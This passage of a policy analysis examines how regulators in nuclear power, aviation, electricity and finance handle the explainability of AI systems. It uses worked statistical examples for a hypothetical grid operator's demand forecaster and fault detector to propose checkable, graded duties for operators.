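The American and British regulators have since supported International RegLab, a project of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency in which regulators, plant operators and technology developers examine an imaginary application together. Official bodies from Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and Spain also support it. According to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), the participants prepared a mock safety case for an AI that detects anomalies in live plant data, much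 as system B does on power lines. They discussed the case at two workshops.

They concluded that explainability is essential to a safety justification but not enough where failure would have serious consequences. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* adds that AI systems must be able to "show their working" in a form that others can measure and audit. This seems to conflict with the three regulators' view that nobody can yet trace how an AI reaches its output, though the two are easier to reconcile if the "working" can include evidence from outside the network. Nuclear News describes hybrid designs in which fixed rules or a physics model corroborate the AI's output.

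Suppose cooling water carries 4,200 kilowatts of heat away from a machine. Each kilogram of water absorbs 4.2 kilojoules per degree, so the flow in kilograms per second is

flow = 4,200 ÷ (4.2 × temperature rise)

When the water warms by 10 °C, the flow is 100 kilograms per second. The AI then reports an anomaly in the pump. If the heat load is unchanged but the temperature rise has grown to 12.5 °C, the flow must have fallen to 80, even if a faulty flow meter still shows 100. This gives the operator a sound reason to act, and an inspector can check it with a calculator, though it doesn't explain why the AI raised the alarm. But a worn bearing may not reduce the flow until the pump fails, so a normal temperature rise doesn't prove that the AI is wrong.

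RegLab's participants were especially cautious about using AI to justify running a plant closer to its limits, and insisted on diverse and redundant barriers for that use. They also suggested independent checks of the data and tight boundaries to keep the AI within the conditions it was trained on. They worried that giving regulators live plant data could shift legal responsibility. If an inspector sees an alarm and does nothing, for example, the operator might later argue that the regulator had accepted the risk.

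The exercise created no new obligations. Its report recommends working groups to develop guidance on verifying AI and on the limits of its use. The website of ONR, the British nuclear regulator, already has a more technical report on characterising AI, in which ONR proposes levels of autonomy and gives an example of a monitor architecture with recovery paths after a fault.

### EASA's proposed rules and their status

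In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA says the proposal responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which apply to aviation through the sector's own safety rules. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), EASA also wants to encourage controlled experiments in lower-risk areas.

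The proposal is not yet binding. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of 10 September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal, which will apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation, is planned for 2026 but had not appeared as of September. Applicants can use the draft to prepare evidence, but they still have to satisfy the existing certification rules and should expect the draft's details to change.

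EASA (2026) sets out four levels of AI in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific. The transmission company's systems can illustrate the four levels.

| Level | What the AI does | Example from a transmission company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | Counts past alarms for an annual report |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information or decide | System B recommends disconnecting a line |
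| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight | A controller shifts load while an operator supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | A controller runs an unstaffed substation |

EASA also considers the effect on safety, so its scheme has the same two dimensions as the nuclear regulators' grid. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying it will at first limit how critical an AI system's function may be. It will also bar safety-related systems from learning while in service. Developers would have to train a new version offline and introduce it through a documented change. System B would already meet that condition, because the company freezes its weights.

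Higher levels may take much longer to approve. A head of training at a flight school told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for Level 2 systems or for Level 3 systems that a person can override, and none before 2050 for Level 3 systems that nobody can override. EASA is already preparing guidance for these higher levels. A draft concept paper that EASA (2026) opened for comment in June covers both systems trained by reinforcement learning and operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

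### Evidence about data and training

EASA accepts that breaking down requirements, as engineers do for conventional software, may not fully describe a learned model's behaviour. It therefore also wants evidence about the model's data and training. The applicant must define the operating domain, explain how it selected and labelled the data, and show that the data represent that domain. The applicant must also show that the model performs well on new data and tolerates disturbances. Halldale adds that EASA expects training and test data to be independent and traceable to their origin.

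For example, a camera system that must recognise runways in four kinds of weather, in three kinds of light and on five types of surface has to work in 60 combinations of conditions. If the developer tests it on 6,000 representative images without an error, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 0.05%. But with 100 images for each combination, the bound for any one combination is about 3%. If the images are spread unevenly, some combinations, such as a snowy runway at night, may have no images at all. A reviewer should therefore ask for the number of images and errors in each combination.

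The required evidence also depends on how much people rely on the output. For AI tools that organisations use in their own work, EASA suggests that a tool may need no qualification (formal evidence that it is fit for its purpose) if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Checking only the items a tool flags does not meet this condition. Suppose an AI examines photographs of 1,000 aircraft panels, five of which are cracked, and flags 20 panels, including four of the cracked ones. A mechanic who inspects only the flagged panels can dismiss the 16 false alarms but will miss the fifth crack. To verify the output fully, the mechanic would have to inspect all 1,000 panels. Similarly, operators who check system B's alarms, but not the periods when it raises none, have not fully verified its output.

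### Explanations for crews and engineers

EASA guidance separates explanations during operation from those that people need during development or afterwards. In its September paper, the agency asks only that the level of explanation suit the safety and operational context. An applicant can't satisfy this with one technical report for everyone.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It argues that AI should meet the same standards as every other aircraft system. Applied literally, the rule would exclude most neural networks, even those with mathematically proven limits on their advice. The association also warns that an AI may invent an answer when it is outside its operating domain, without telling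 the crew. This risk is serious, but a separate domain monitor would address it more directly than an explanation of the network.

Developers are responding with systems that display their reasoning. One of the ten finalists in a competition for AI systems at EASA's September 2026 conference was a cockpit assistant from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty. Ryan reports that the company describes the assistant's reasoning as traceable and says that the pilot makes the decision. Being a finalist does not certify the system, and a reviewer would still have to check whether the displayed reasoning matches what the software computed and whether a busy crew has time to read it. EASA cautions that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough.

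### Power: binding standards that predate AI

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grids. In the United States, these standards become mandatory once the federal energy regulator approves them, and companies that break them can be fined. NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations includes an industry survey and advice on human factors, but it is not binding.

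These standards mostly regulate what an operator must achieve, whatever software it uses. TOP-001, for example, requires transmission operators to ensure that someone assesses the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. TOP-010 requires a procedure for judging the quality of the analysis behind that assessment and reporting the result to the control room. System B probably falls outside both, because it monitors the condition of equipment. They would cover a neural network that calculated power flows for the assessment, although neither was written with neural networks in mind.

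Suppose a grid has 100 lines, and the operator wants to know what happens if any two fail. There are 4,950 pairs, and at one second per pair the full calculation would take more than 80 minutes, which is too long. A neural network could screen every pair, and the full calculation could then check the 500 that look worst in just over eight minutes. The operator should also check 100 randomly chosen pairs from the remaining 4,450. If none is dangerous, up to 3% of the rest, or about 130 pairs, could still be. After a full day of such checks without finding a dangerous pair, the upper bound would fall to about 0.06%, or three pairs, provided conditions on the grid stayed similar. These checks provide evidence about the quality of the analysis without requiring an explanation of the network.

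Another standard, CIP-010, covers changes to important control-system computers. Operators have to record which software is installed and authorise changes to it. Retraining can change a model's behaviour without changing the program that runs it, so a record of program versions might not show the change. The company should list the weights file separately, with its own version number, even if auditors don't require it. It should also check NERC's current projects for AI requirements before each major update.

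### Ofgem's AI lab

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, tests companies' plans by discussing them with independent experts. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) describes a session in February on a generative AI system that would organise an energy company's old equipment records and fill in missing information. The company hoped eventually to use the improved records for predictive maintenance.

Participants treated transparency, explainability and audit trails as operational requirements. In their view, engineers need a clear rationale for each result, a confidence level and a record of what the system changed and why. Engineers also need to distinguish original data from the AI's inferences. The findings are the participants' views, not Ofgem's policy, though the regulator is considering them as it reviews its AI guidance, first published in May 2025. Taking part doesn't amount to approval, and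 companies remain responsible for complying with the applicable rules.

Labelling the inferences matters because people can later mistake a guess for a fact. Suppose the company has 10,000 transformers, and the AI fills in the installation year for 2,000 of them. If 5% of these guesses are wrong, 100 transformers will have the wrong age on record, and a maintenance model may schedule their inspections too late. An engineer looking for the errors has to check 2,000 records if the guesses are labelled, and all 10,000 if they aren't.

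The company can estimate the AI's error rate by hiding known installation years and asking the AI to fill them in. But records with missing dates may belong to older equipment, so this test may be too easy. A better test is to send crews to read the nameplates on a random sample of the 2,000. If the AI is right about all 60 transformers in such a sample, its error rate could still be as high as 5%. Ofgem's participants worried about this kind of misplaced confidence in synthetic data. A written rationale from the AI would not solve the problem, because a model can give a plausible reason for a wrong year.

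### Finance: accepting limited explanations with safeguards

Banks use models to decide whom to lend to and how much capital to hold against losses. In 2011, two US banking regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued model-risk guidance called SR 11-7. It told banks to keep an inventory of their models and have reviewers independent of the developers challenge each model. These reviewers examine whether the design makes sense, monitor the model in use and compare its predictions with what happened. Such guidance is not law, and regulators can replace it without legislation, so a bank has to check which version its supervisor now applies.

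The first of those tasks is the hardest for a neural network. *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, finds that many existing guidelines don't mention explainability but imply it by requiring documentation, validation and independent review. These requirements would be hard to meet with complex AI models, and harder still when the models come from outside suppliers. The paper also warns that explanation methods can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading, so a bank can't solve the problem just by adding one.

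The institute's paper suggests that regulators may need to accept less explainability in return for better performance, if banks assess the risks properly and add safeguards. For models that determine a bank's required capital, regulators could restrict AI to certain types of risk or impose an output floor. The paper gives its authors' views and does not bind banks or their supervisors.

An output floor limits how far a model's result can fall below that of a standard method. Basel III, the international standard for bank capital, sets a floor for banks' own risk models at 72.5% of the standard result once fully phased in. In simplified terms, if the standard method requires €100 million of capital and the bank's model calculates €60 million, the bank has to hold €72.5 million. The floor applies whether the model's lower figure reflects a real reduction in risk or an error that nobody can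 explain.

A grid operator could use the same idea for system A. Suppose the old forecasting method sets the reserve at 500 megawatts and system A sets it at 350. With a floor at 80% of the old figure, the operator would buy 400. It would save less money when system A is right, but it would limit the shortage when system A is wrong. The floor is only as reliable as the old method, though, and if the grid needs 450 megawatts that day, the operator will still be 50 short.

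System B has no equivalent, because a missed fault produces no number to set a minimum for. Banks also have far more results to learn from. A bank with 100,000 similar loans and a default rate of 2% sees about 2,000 defaults a year. If the rate rose to 2.2%, the extra 200 would stand out from the usual random variation of about 44, assuming that borrowers default independently. In a recession they don't, so even banks can't rely on the count alone. The transmission company has only 50 faults a year. Capital reserves also can't prevent a fire, although they can pay for the burnt equipment. An infrastructure regulator that follows the financial approach therefore needs stronger safeguards to make up for the missing explanation.

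### How the sectors compare

| Sector and source | Evidence | Is it binding? | If nobody can fully explain the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC | How the AI can fail, limits on its outputs, independent protection | No, but the operator's duty to control risks is | Base the safety case on simpler systems, or don't use the AI if failure would be too serious |
| Nuclear: OECD NEA | Auditable justification and well-governed data | No | Keep several layers of protection |
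| Aviation: EASA | Data, training, tests across the operating domain, a workable human role | Not yet for the AI proposal; existing certification rules are | Give each user an explanation that fits the task, and restrict the AI's function |
| North American power: NERC | Quality of real-time analysis, control of software changes | The white paper is not; the standards are | TOP-010 and CIP-010 set no separate test for explanations |
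| British power: Ofgem's lab | Rationale, confidence levels, audit trail, labelled inferences | No | Show the uncertainty and let skilled staff challenge the output |
| Finance: BIS | Documentation, independent review, monitoring | The paper is not; national rules vary | Accept the model with safeguards, restrict its use or set an output floor |

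## Setting explainability obligations that operators can meet

A binding duty has to be more precise than "the company shall ensure that its AI is explainable." If a regulator put only that sentence into a company's licence, one inspector of system B might accept a list of SHAP values for each alarm, another might want reasons that a control-room operator could use, and a third might reject any neural network. The company couldn't tell in advance which inspector it had to satisfy.

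### Four tests of a reasonable duty

Before imposing a duty, a regulator can put it through four tests.

| Test | Question to ask | Example of a duty that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Can the company meet it with known methods? | State the exact probability that the model will fail |
| Checkable | Would two inspectors with the same evidence reach the same verdict? | Make the display "clear enough" |
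| Useful | Which accident would it prevent or make less harmful? | Attach SHAP values to every alarm, whether or not anyone reads them |
| Well placed | Does the party that must comply hold the information? | Make a utility list the data its supplier used for training |

A reasonable duty passes all four tests. The usefulness test is the easiest to forget, because duties that are simple to meet and check often do little to improve safety. A company can produce SHAP values automatically and an inspector can count them, but they don't make an alarm more likely to be real. Explanations can also lead people to follow wrong advice.

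If an operator cannot meet an explainability duty, the regulator can often make it workable by rewording it or assigning it to another party. For example, the supplier can list its own training data. EU law already divides duties this way between the provider and the deployer of a high-risk AI system.

People disagree about how much explanation a regulator should require, and the tests don't resolve this. Some would allow only interpretable models where the stakes are high, some would judge a model by its results, and others would accept a limited explanation if the operator adds safeguards.

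### Allowing only interpretable models

Rudin has yet to find a high-stakes application that needs a complete black box, and gives examples where one did harm or added nothing. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google used a company's machine-learning model that rated the air as good when other models showed it was dangerous. Outsiders can't find out why. A free government index would have given a reliable answer. In criminal justice, three short rules based on age, past offences and sex predict reoffending about as accurately as the proprietary program COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information.

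Using so many inputs is a risk. Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms contain an error. If each of system B's 200 sensors independently gave a wrong reading 1% of the time, 87% of snapshots would include at least one. For a model with ten inputs, the figure would be 10%. An operator can also adjust an interpretable model's score for something its inputs leave out. If a crew has just fitted a heater beside a joint for a test, the operator can see how much the joint's temperature added to the score and discount it.

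Rudin suggests two rules. One would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The other, weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are.

The ban is hard to apply to system B because faults are so rare. Suppose the network catches two faults a year, or 4% of the total, that an explainable boosting machine (EBM) misses, and the EBM catches none that the network misses. The company might want to wait three years, until it has seen six such faults, before trusting the difference, since two equally good models would produce a result that one-sided only one time in 32. Until then, the outcome would depend on who has the burden of proof. If the company has it, it must use the EBM and miss two more faults a year. The company can keep the network if the burden is on the regulator,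 but the network may turn out to be no better.

The reporting rule passes all four tests. The company already has the data, an inspector can rerun the comparison, and the result shows whether the opaque model performs better than the EBM. A company that prefers its neural network could build the EBM carelessly to make it look worse. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to discourage this, but a regulator can also have an independent analyst build the EBM from the same data. BIS suggests a similar rule for banks, which could be required to show how much a complex model improves on simpler ones across a range of very different inputs.

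### Judging a model by its performance

The case for relying on results rather than explanations comes largely from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Plausible explanations have also sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons treating breast cancer used to remove the chest muscles along with the breast because they reasoned that taking more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked just as well.

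*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretable systems against the charge that preferring them to more accurate ones may be a "lethal prejudice". If that charge is right, a regulator who insists on a less accurate model because people can follow it is choosing avoidable harm.

People don't fully explain their decisions either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, agree that transparency matters but worry that society holds automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because people overestimate how transparent human decisions are. An operator who disconnects a line can say that a joint looked too hot, but can't describe what happened in their brain and may have thought of that reason afterwards. Young (2022) reports research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues at New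 York University, who think people object to opaque algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people are opaque but argues that their opacity is less dangerous, because the hidden processes behind human decisions are stable and much the same in everyone, whereas AI systems change quickly and differ from one another. Hill's main examples are AI that threatens humanity and AI that discriminates in new ways, but the point also applies to a fault detector. An experienced operator is unlikely to suddenly forget what an overheating joint looks like, while a retrained network may miss a fault that the old version caught. This is a good reason to demand more evidence about an AI than about a person, but not necessarily more explanation, because a company can detect such a change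 by running both versions on the same faults.

Engineers can also inspect and redesign software in ways they can't with a brain. In 2018, flight-control software on Lion Air Flight 610 repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a sensor gave a false angle, and 189 people died. A pilot who had done the same might have explained that the nose seemed too high, but to prevent another crash, engineers needed to know that the software relied on a single sensor. Regulators should ask for such design information where a company can supply it, even though nobody could ask the same of a person.

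Trust in control room operators rests on simulator training, examinations, set limits on their work and records of what they did. The equivalents for an AI are test results, an operating domain, output limits and logs, none of which requires a complete explanation.

Relying on performance alone takes a lot of data. A drug trial can enrol thousands of patients, and the drug stays the same afterwards. The company has only 50 faults a year, and both its network and its grid change. Performance is a good enough basis for approving system A, because the company can compare that system's output with metered demand 8,760 times a year. For system B, a year with no missed faults is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 5.8%.

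### Accepting limited explanation with safeguards

BIS would attach conditions to any waiver of explainability standards. The model would have to be clearly and significantly better than simpler ones, with only a limited gap in its explanation. A bank using the model would also need safeguards, such as frequent tests of whether the outputs stay consistent, closer human oversight and automatic "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme conditions. For the most important uses, the bank would have to be ready to stop using the model quickly if a flaw appeared.

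This approach lets a company benefit from a model that nobody can fully explain, and it directs the company's effort towards things it can do. But the safeguards can become a box-ticking exercise. For example, a "human in the loop" who approves every recommendation provides no protection. The term "limited gap" is also almost as vague as "explainable".

System B would fail BIS's condition on performance, because 50 faults a year are too few to prove that it is clearly better than an EBM. An infrastructure regulator can instead require that the plant remain acceptably safe even if the AI gives the worst possible output, or none, at the worst possible time. Engineers can often show this by testing relays, fixed limits and other conventional equipment. The regulator can then mostly leave it to the company to decide whether the AI is worth its cost.

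For infrastructure, this is the best of the three approaches, with two additions. First, the company should report how well an interpretable model performs, as Rudin proposes, although a regulator can ask for less where results are frequent enough to judge the model by them. Second, the waiver should expire when the company retrains the model or changes the protection around it, because the reasons for the waiver may no longer hold.

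### Which duties pass

| Duty | Can the company meet it? | How an inspector can check it | Risk it reduces | Who holds the information | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of AI systems | Yes | Look for recently bought AI products in the list | Forgotten systems that nobody monitors | Company | Yes |
| Stated operating domain | Yes | Pick unusual days and see whether the monitor flagged them | Reliance on the AI in untested conditions | Company and supplier | Yes |
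| Test results with confidence bounds | Yes | Recalculate the bounds from the counts | Too much confidence in a short record | Whoever ran the tests | Yes |
| Logs | Yes | Ask for the record of a random alarm | Accidents that nobody can investigate | Company | Yes |
| Reconstruction of incidents | The output, yes; the cause, not always | Rerun the stored inputs | A repeat of the same accident | Company, if it keeps old versions | Yes, for the output |
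| Notice of model changes | Yes | Compare the installed file with the tested one | Evidence that belongs to an old model | Whoever changes the model | Yes |
| Evidence that explanations are faithful | Sometimes | Repeat a test with a planted cause | Repairs to the wrong part | Whoever provides the explanations | Only where someone relies on them |
| Rehearsed fallback | Yes | Watch a drill | Loss of control when the AI fails | Company | Yes |
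| Complete causal explanation of every output | Not in useful terms for most neural networks | No agreed standard | Unclear | Nobody | No |

An inventory should list the components that rely on the AI as well as the models, as CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend. This helps staff predict what else will stop working if they switch the AI off. The agencies also recommend giving the AI its own identity in the logs, so that an investigator can distinguish its actions from those of a person or an ordinary program.

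An inspector can check in seconds whether a model has changed by using a file fingerprint, a short code that a standard program calculates from the file's contents. Changing even one of system B's 30,301 parameters produces a different code. If the fingerprint in the test report doesn't match that of the installed file, the company has either changed the model or tested another one.

The duty to reconstruct incidents needs careful wording. The company can reproduce system B's score exactly, but it can only estimate how much one document influenced an answer from its language-model agent. A rule requiring the company to state the cause of a particular answer would encourage it to invent one.

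Evidence that an explanation method is faithful to the model is useful only if someone acts on the explanations. If maintenance engineers use SHAP to decide which joint to replace, an unfaithful method could send them to the wrong one. If operators see only readings and past results, a regulator shouldn't make the company produce SHAP values just so they can be tested.

A duty to give a complete causal explanation of system B's scores would be either useless or impossible to meet. The company could give a complete and accurate account by printing the 30,100 multiplications behind a score, along with the additions. An inspector could check every step, but no operator or engineer could do anything with the printout. If the regulator instead wants complete reasons in terms of joints, loads and weather, no known method can supply them for a network like this. A short decision tree could meet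 the duty easily, but a regulator who wants to allow only such models should say so openly and take responsibility for any loss of accuracy.

### Matching duties to consequences and time

Not every AI system needs to be subject to all these duties. *Navigating the Neural Network* (2024) proposes sorting financial uses of AI by their potential impact and risks, so that regulators can set different explainability requirements for each group. BIS also favours grading but describes a problem with how banks do it. Some guidelines treat a model as riskier if it is complex or hard to explain, and riskier models face stricter requirements, so the strictest explainability requirements can fall on the models that are hardest to explain.

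To avoid setting explainability obligations that operators cannot meet, an infrastructure regulator can grade them according to the harm a wrong output could do and the time people have to check it.

| If the AI is wrong | People have time to check | People have too little time, or there is nothing to check |
|---|---|---|
| It costs money or uses up reserves | Inventory, operating domain, test results, notice of changes, simple fallback | The same, plus a limit on the output |
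| It could damage equipment or cut off some customers | Also logs, reconstruction, comparison with an interpretable model and fallback drills | Also independent protection or a second way to detect the problem |
| It could kill people or cause a long, widespread blackout | Also the regulator's approval of each new version | Refuse, unless independent protection prevents the harm whatever the AI does |

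Each cell includes the duties in the cells above it and to its left. The duty to provide evidence that explanations are faithful applies in any cell where people rely on them.

The company has to measure the checking time in an alarm flood as well as on a normal day.

A missed fault belongs in the right-hand column no matter how much time there is, because system B raises no alarm, so nobody knows to check. A regulator who looks only at the alarms would place system B in the left-hand column and overlook its most dangerous kind of error.

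A regulator can refuse one use of a model and allow another. If the company connected system B directly to the switches, its 526 false alarms a year would disconnect healthy lines about ten times a week. A regulator should refuse that use. But refusing the model altogether would rule out using it as an adviser, which can be a clear improvement. If inspections alone found 70% of developing faults, 15 a year would go unnoticed, compared with about three at the upper bound of system B's miss rate.

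A learned controller that sets the chlorine dose at a waterworks is a harder case because too much chlorine could harm customers and nobody checks each adjustment. If the only chlorine sensor is the one the controller uses, the regulator should refuse permission. The operator could then install a separate analyser that stops dosing if chlorine reaches a fixed limit. The operator would also need to store enough treated water to supply customers during the stoppage, since untreated water can also be dangerous. The regulator could reconsider once both are in place, even though the controller would be no easier to explain.

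A regulator should also refuse permission if the company can't state the operating domain, has no fallback that works at the busiest time of year, or wants a language model to make safety decisions. More detailed explanations wouldn't solve any of these problems.

### Suppliers who withhold information

A utility often buys its AI from a supplier that treats the design as a trade secret. Banks have the same problem. In a British survey cited by BIS, about half of the financial firms that responded only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from outside suppliers. Bank regulators have responded in different ways. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a supplier's model unfit for purpose if the bank doesn't fully understand it. US guidance lets banks rely more on testing how the outputs respond to changes in the inputs and on comparing the model with others. Japan's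 regulator accepts that a bank may have to use the best information it can get.

If applied to infrastructure, the Emirati rule would exclude most neural networks, since even their developers don't fully understand them. The Japanese approach could reward a supplier for disclosing as little as possible. A regulator can do better by separating what a utility can find out for itself from what only the supplier knows.

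The utility can measure false alarms and misses without seeing the model's design. It doesn't need the supplier's list of training events if it tests the model on faults that happened after delivery, because a model frozen at delivery can't have trained on them. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the utility can send it the same stored snapshots every day. If the scores change, someone has altered the model or the software around it. This works for a detector like system B but is less reliable for a language model, whose answers vary even when nothing has been altered.

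Only the supplier can report faults that other customers have found or changes it plans to make. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest purchase terms that cover much of this:

- The supplier describes the AI features in the contract and provides a software bill of materials, which is a list of the product's components.
- It identifies where it hosts the models.
- It informs customers if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.
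- It follows the operator's policy on where operating data may go and whether it may use them for training.
- The operator controls when to switch AI features on or off.

The agencies also advise operators to ask whether the product can run on their premises without a constant internet connection. If the supplier's service goes down during a storm, a detector that depends on it stops working when operators are most likely to need it.

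These terms are voluntary, and a small utility has little power to negotiate them. A regulator can help by publishing a standard contract and announcing that it won't approve high-consequence systems without it. The contract should also cover notice of model changes and access to old versions. A supplier that fears a customer will leak its secrets can show them to the regulator or an independent assessor instead. If the supplier refuses this too, the regulator can't check the system, and the utility should buy a different system.

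### Details that would help an attacker

A thorough file on system B would be useful to someone planning to damage the grid. It might include the faults the detector misses, the adversarial inputs that fool it and the sensors it shares with the protection system. CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that network diagrams, equipment lists and control logic remain valuable to attackers for years. Readings such as voltages and temperatures become outdated sooner, but a model trained on them may preserve some of that information for longer.

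The company can therefore disclose different things to different people:

| Who can see it | What they can see |
|---|---|
| The public | Purpose, whether the AI controls equipment, overall test results, number of serious incidents |
| The regulator | Operating domain, detailed results, changes, incident reports |
| Inspectors, on the company's premises only | Weights, adversarial inputs, shared sensors, network diagrams |

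Keeping the most sensitive material on each utility's premises also avoids gathering information about every utility's weaknesses on the regulator's computers. The regulator can store a fingerprint of the weights file instead of the file itself. If there is an accident two years later, investigators can use the fingerprint to confirm that the company has handed over the original model.

Companies may also use security as an excuse to hide poor results. A regulator can ask what an outsider could do with the information. Knowing that system B misses faults on line 7 whenever a particular sensor freezes would help someone choose which fault to cause, so the company can keep that confidential. It can still publish that the system might miss 5.8% of faults, because that figure doesn't show which ones.

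### Small utilities

Paperwork takes a small company about as much time as a large one. If a full explainability file took 400 hours to prepare, a utility with five staff, each working 1,700 hours a year, would spend nearly 5% of its working time on it. For a large company, the share would be negligible. But a small waterworks can poison a town, so a regulator shouldn't exempt utilities on size alone.

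Sharing the work is safer. The supplier can test the model once and give every customer the same core file, and each utility then adds its own operating domain, inventory and fallback drill. Utilities can also pool their test records. A utility with five faults in a year and no misses can claim only that the miss rate is below 45%. Twenty such utilities would have 100 faults between them, and if the model missed none, they could claim a miss rate below 3%. This works only if they all use the same version on similar equipment, and each utility has to report any miss to all the others.

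Operators could also pay for an interpretable model together. Rudin suggests that a developer could receive a lump sum for building the model and then release it publicly, which would remove the incentive to keep it secret. Twenty small utilities with the same type of pump could share the cost of one additive model, and their engineers could read its curves without hiring a specialist.

A small utility may also decide that it doesn't need AI. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to consider whether they have the capacity to maintain an AI system before buying one. A fixed rule that triggers an alarm when a pump is 30 °C hotter than usual will miss some faults, but two people can understand it, test it and keep it working. A utility with too few staff to run the plant when the AI fails shouldn't depend on the AI, even if the supplier's documentation is complete.

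### A short file for the demand forecaster

The company can document system A on one page. With invented test results, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry for system A |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Forecasts hourly demand for the next day so that staff can arrange reserves |
| Version | File fingerprint and date of installation |
| Operating domain | Temperatures from −15 °C to 38 °C, current customers and tariffs |
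| Test results | Average error of 2%. Demand exceeded the forecast by more than 400 megawatts on 3 of 365 days. The 95% upper bound is 2.1% of days, or about eight a year |
| Output limit | The company always buys at least 400 megawatts of reserve |
| Fallback | The old forecasting method, which staff use for one day every month |
| Changes | The company compares each new version with the old one on the past year's demand |

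The file counts bad days instead of bad hours because one missed heatwave can spoil 12 forecasts in a row. An inspector needs only the forecasts and the metered demand to check the file. The bound assumes that bad days are independent, so the inspector should also check whether the three bad days came from the same hot week.

The company doesn't have to explain individual forecasts. Staff may still prefer an additive forecaster, and the company can choose one for that reason, but the law doesn't need to require it. If the company later connected system A to software that cuts off customers automatically, the short file would no longer be enough.

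### A full file for the anomaly detector

System B needs more, because its errors can damage equipment or start a fire. Some of the entries are again invented.

| Item | Entry for system B |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Recommends disconnecting one line at a time. It has no connection to the switches |
| Version | File fingerprint, date of installation and list of training events |
| Operating domain | The layouts, loads and weather in the tests. Conditions were outside it on 11 days last year |
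| Missed faults | None of 50. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 5.8% |
| False alarms | 526 last year, compared with 50 real alarms |
| Interpretable alternative | An EBM missed five of the same 50 faults, too few to show a clear difference |
| Explanations | Engineers use SHAP to plan repairs. It found the planted cause in 19 of 20 trials |
| Time to check an alarm | 40 seconds, with ten minutes normally available. In an alarm flood, operators see only the highest-scoring alarms and an engineer checks the rest |
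| Independent protection | Relays, and temperature alarms with their own sensors. The alarms caught 40 of the 50 faults |
| Fallback | A fixed temperature rule and extra inspections. In the last drill, operators found the fault in six minutes |
| Records | The company stores inputs, scores, advice and operators' responses for five years |
| Changes | The company runs old and new versions on all 250 stored faults and informs the regulator before installation |
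| Not known | How many of the faults that system B misses the temperature alarms would catch |

The last entry may be the most important. The temperature alarms caught 40 of the 50 faults, but system B caught all 50, so the company can't measure how often the alarms catch faults that system B misses. Until it has better evidence, especially for faults that produce little heat, its safety case shouldn't rely on the alarms to catch any of them.

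The regulator could then approve system B as an adviser, on condition that the company continues its line inspections at the old frequency. With up to three missed faults a year and no proven second way to catch them, the inspections are still part of the protection, even if the company bought the detector to save on them. The company can ask to reduce inspections when it has a longer record or has tested the alarms on faults with little heat.

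### Replacing a vague duty

It is reasonable for CISA and ASD's ACSC to advise operators to ask for clear documentation of an AI's decisions, but a regulator who turned that advice into a licence condition would get something like this:

"The operator shall ensure that the AI system's decisions are transparent and explainable."

For system B, a checkable replacement could read:

1. Before installing a model, the operator shall report how many faults it tested, how many the model missed, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate and the number of false alarms.
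2. With each alarm, the operator shall show control-room staff the suspected location, the share of past alarms with similar scores that were real, whether conditions are within the tested domain, and an instrument that the model does not use.
3. The operator shall store the inputs, model version, score, advice and response for every alarm for five years. On request, it shall reproduce any score to within 0.001 in two working days.
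4. If staff use explanations to choose repairs, the operator shall test the explanation method on planted causes each time it changes the model, and report the results.
5. Twice a year, the operator shall run a drill without the AI and report how long staff took to find the fault.

The 0.001 allows for differences in rounding. The regulator would have to change some details for another system, such as a language model that can't reproduce its answers exactly. The regulator could also drop the second rule for a model that raises no alarms.

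An inspector can check the third rule by choosing 30 alarms at random and asking the company to reproduce their scores. If all 30 match, probably no more than about 10% of the year's records are defective. The inspector can then show a few of the same alarms to an operator in the control room and ask how likely each is to be real and which instrument would confirm it. If the operator can't answer, the company has to improve the display or the training, even if every score matched.
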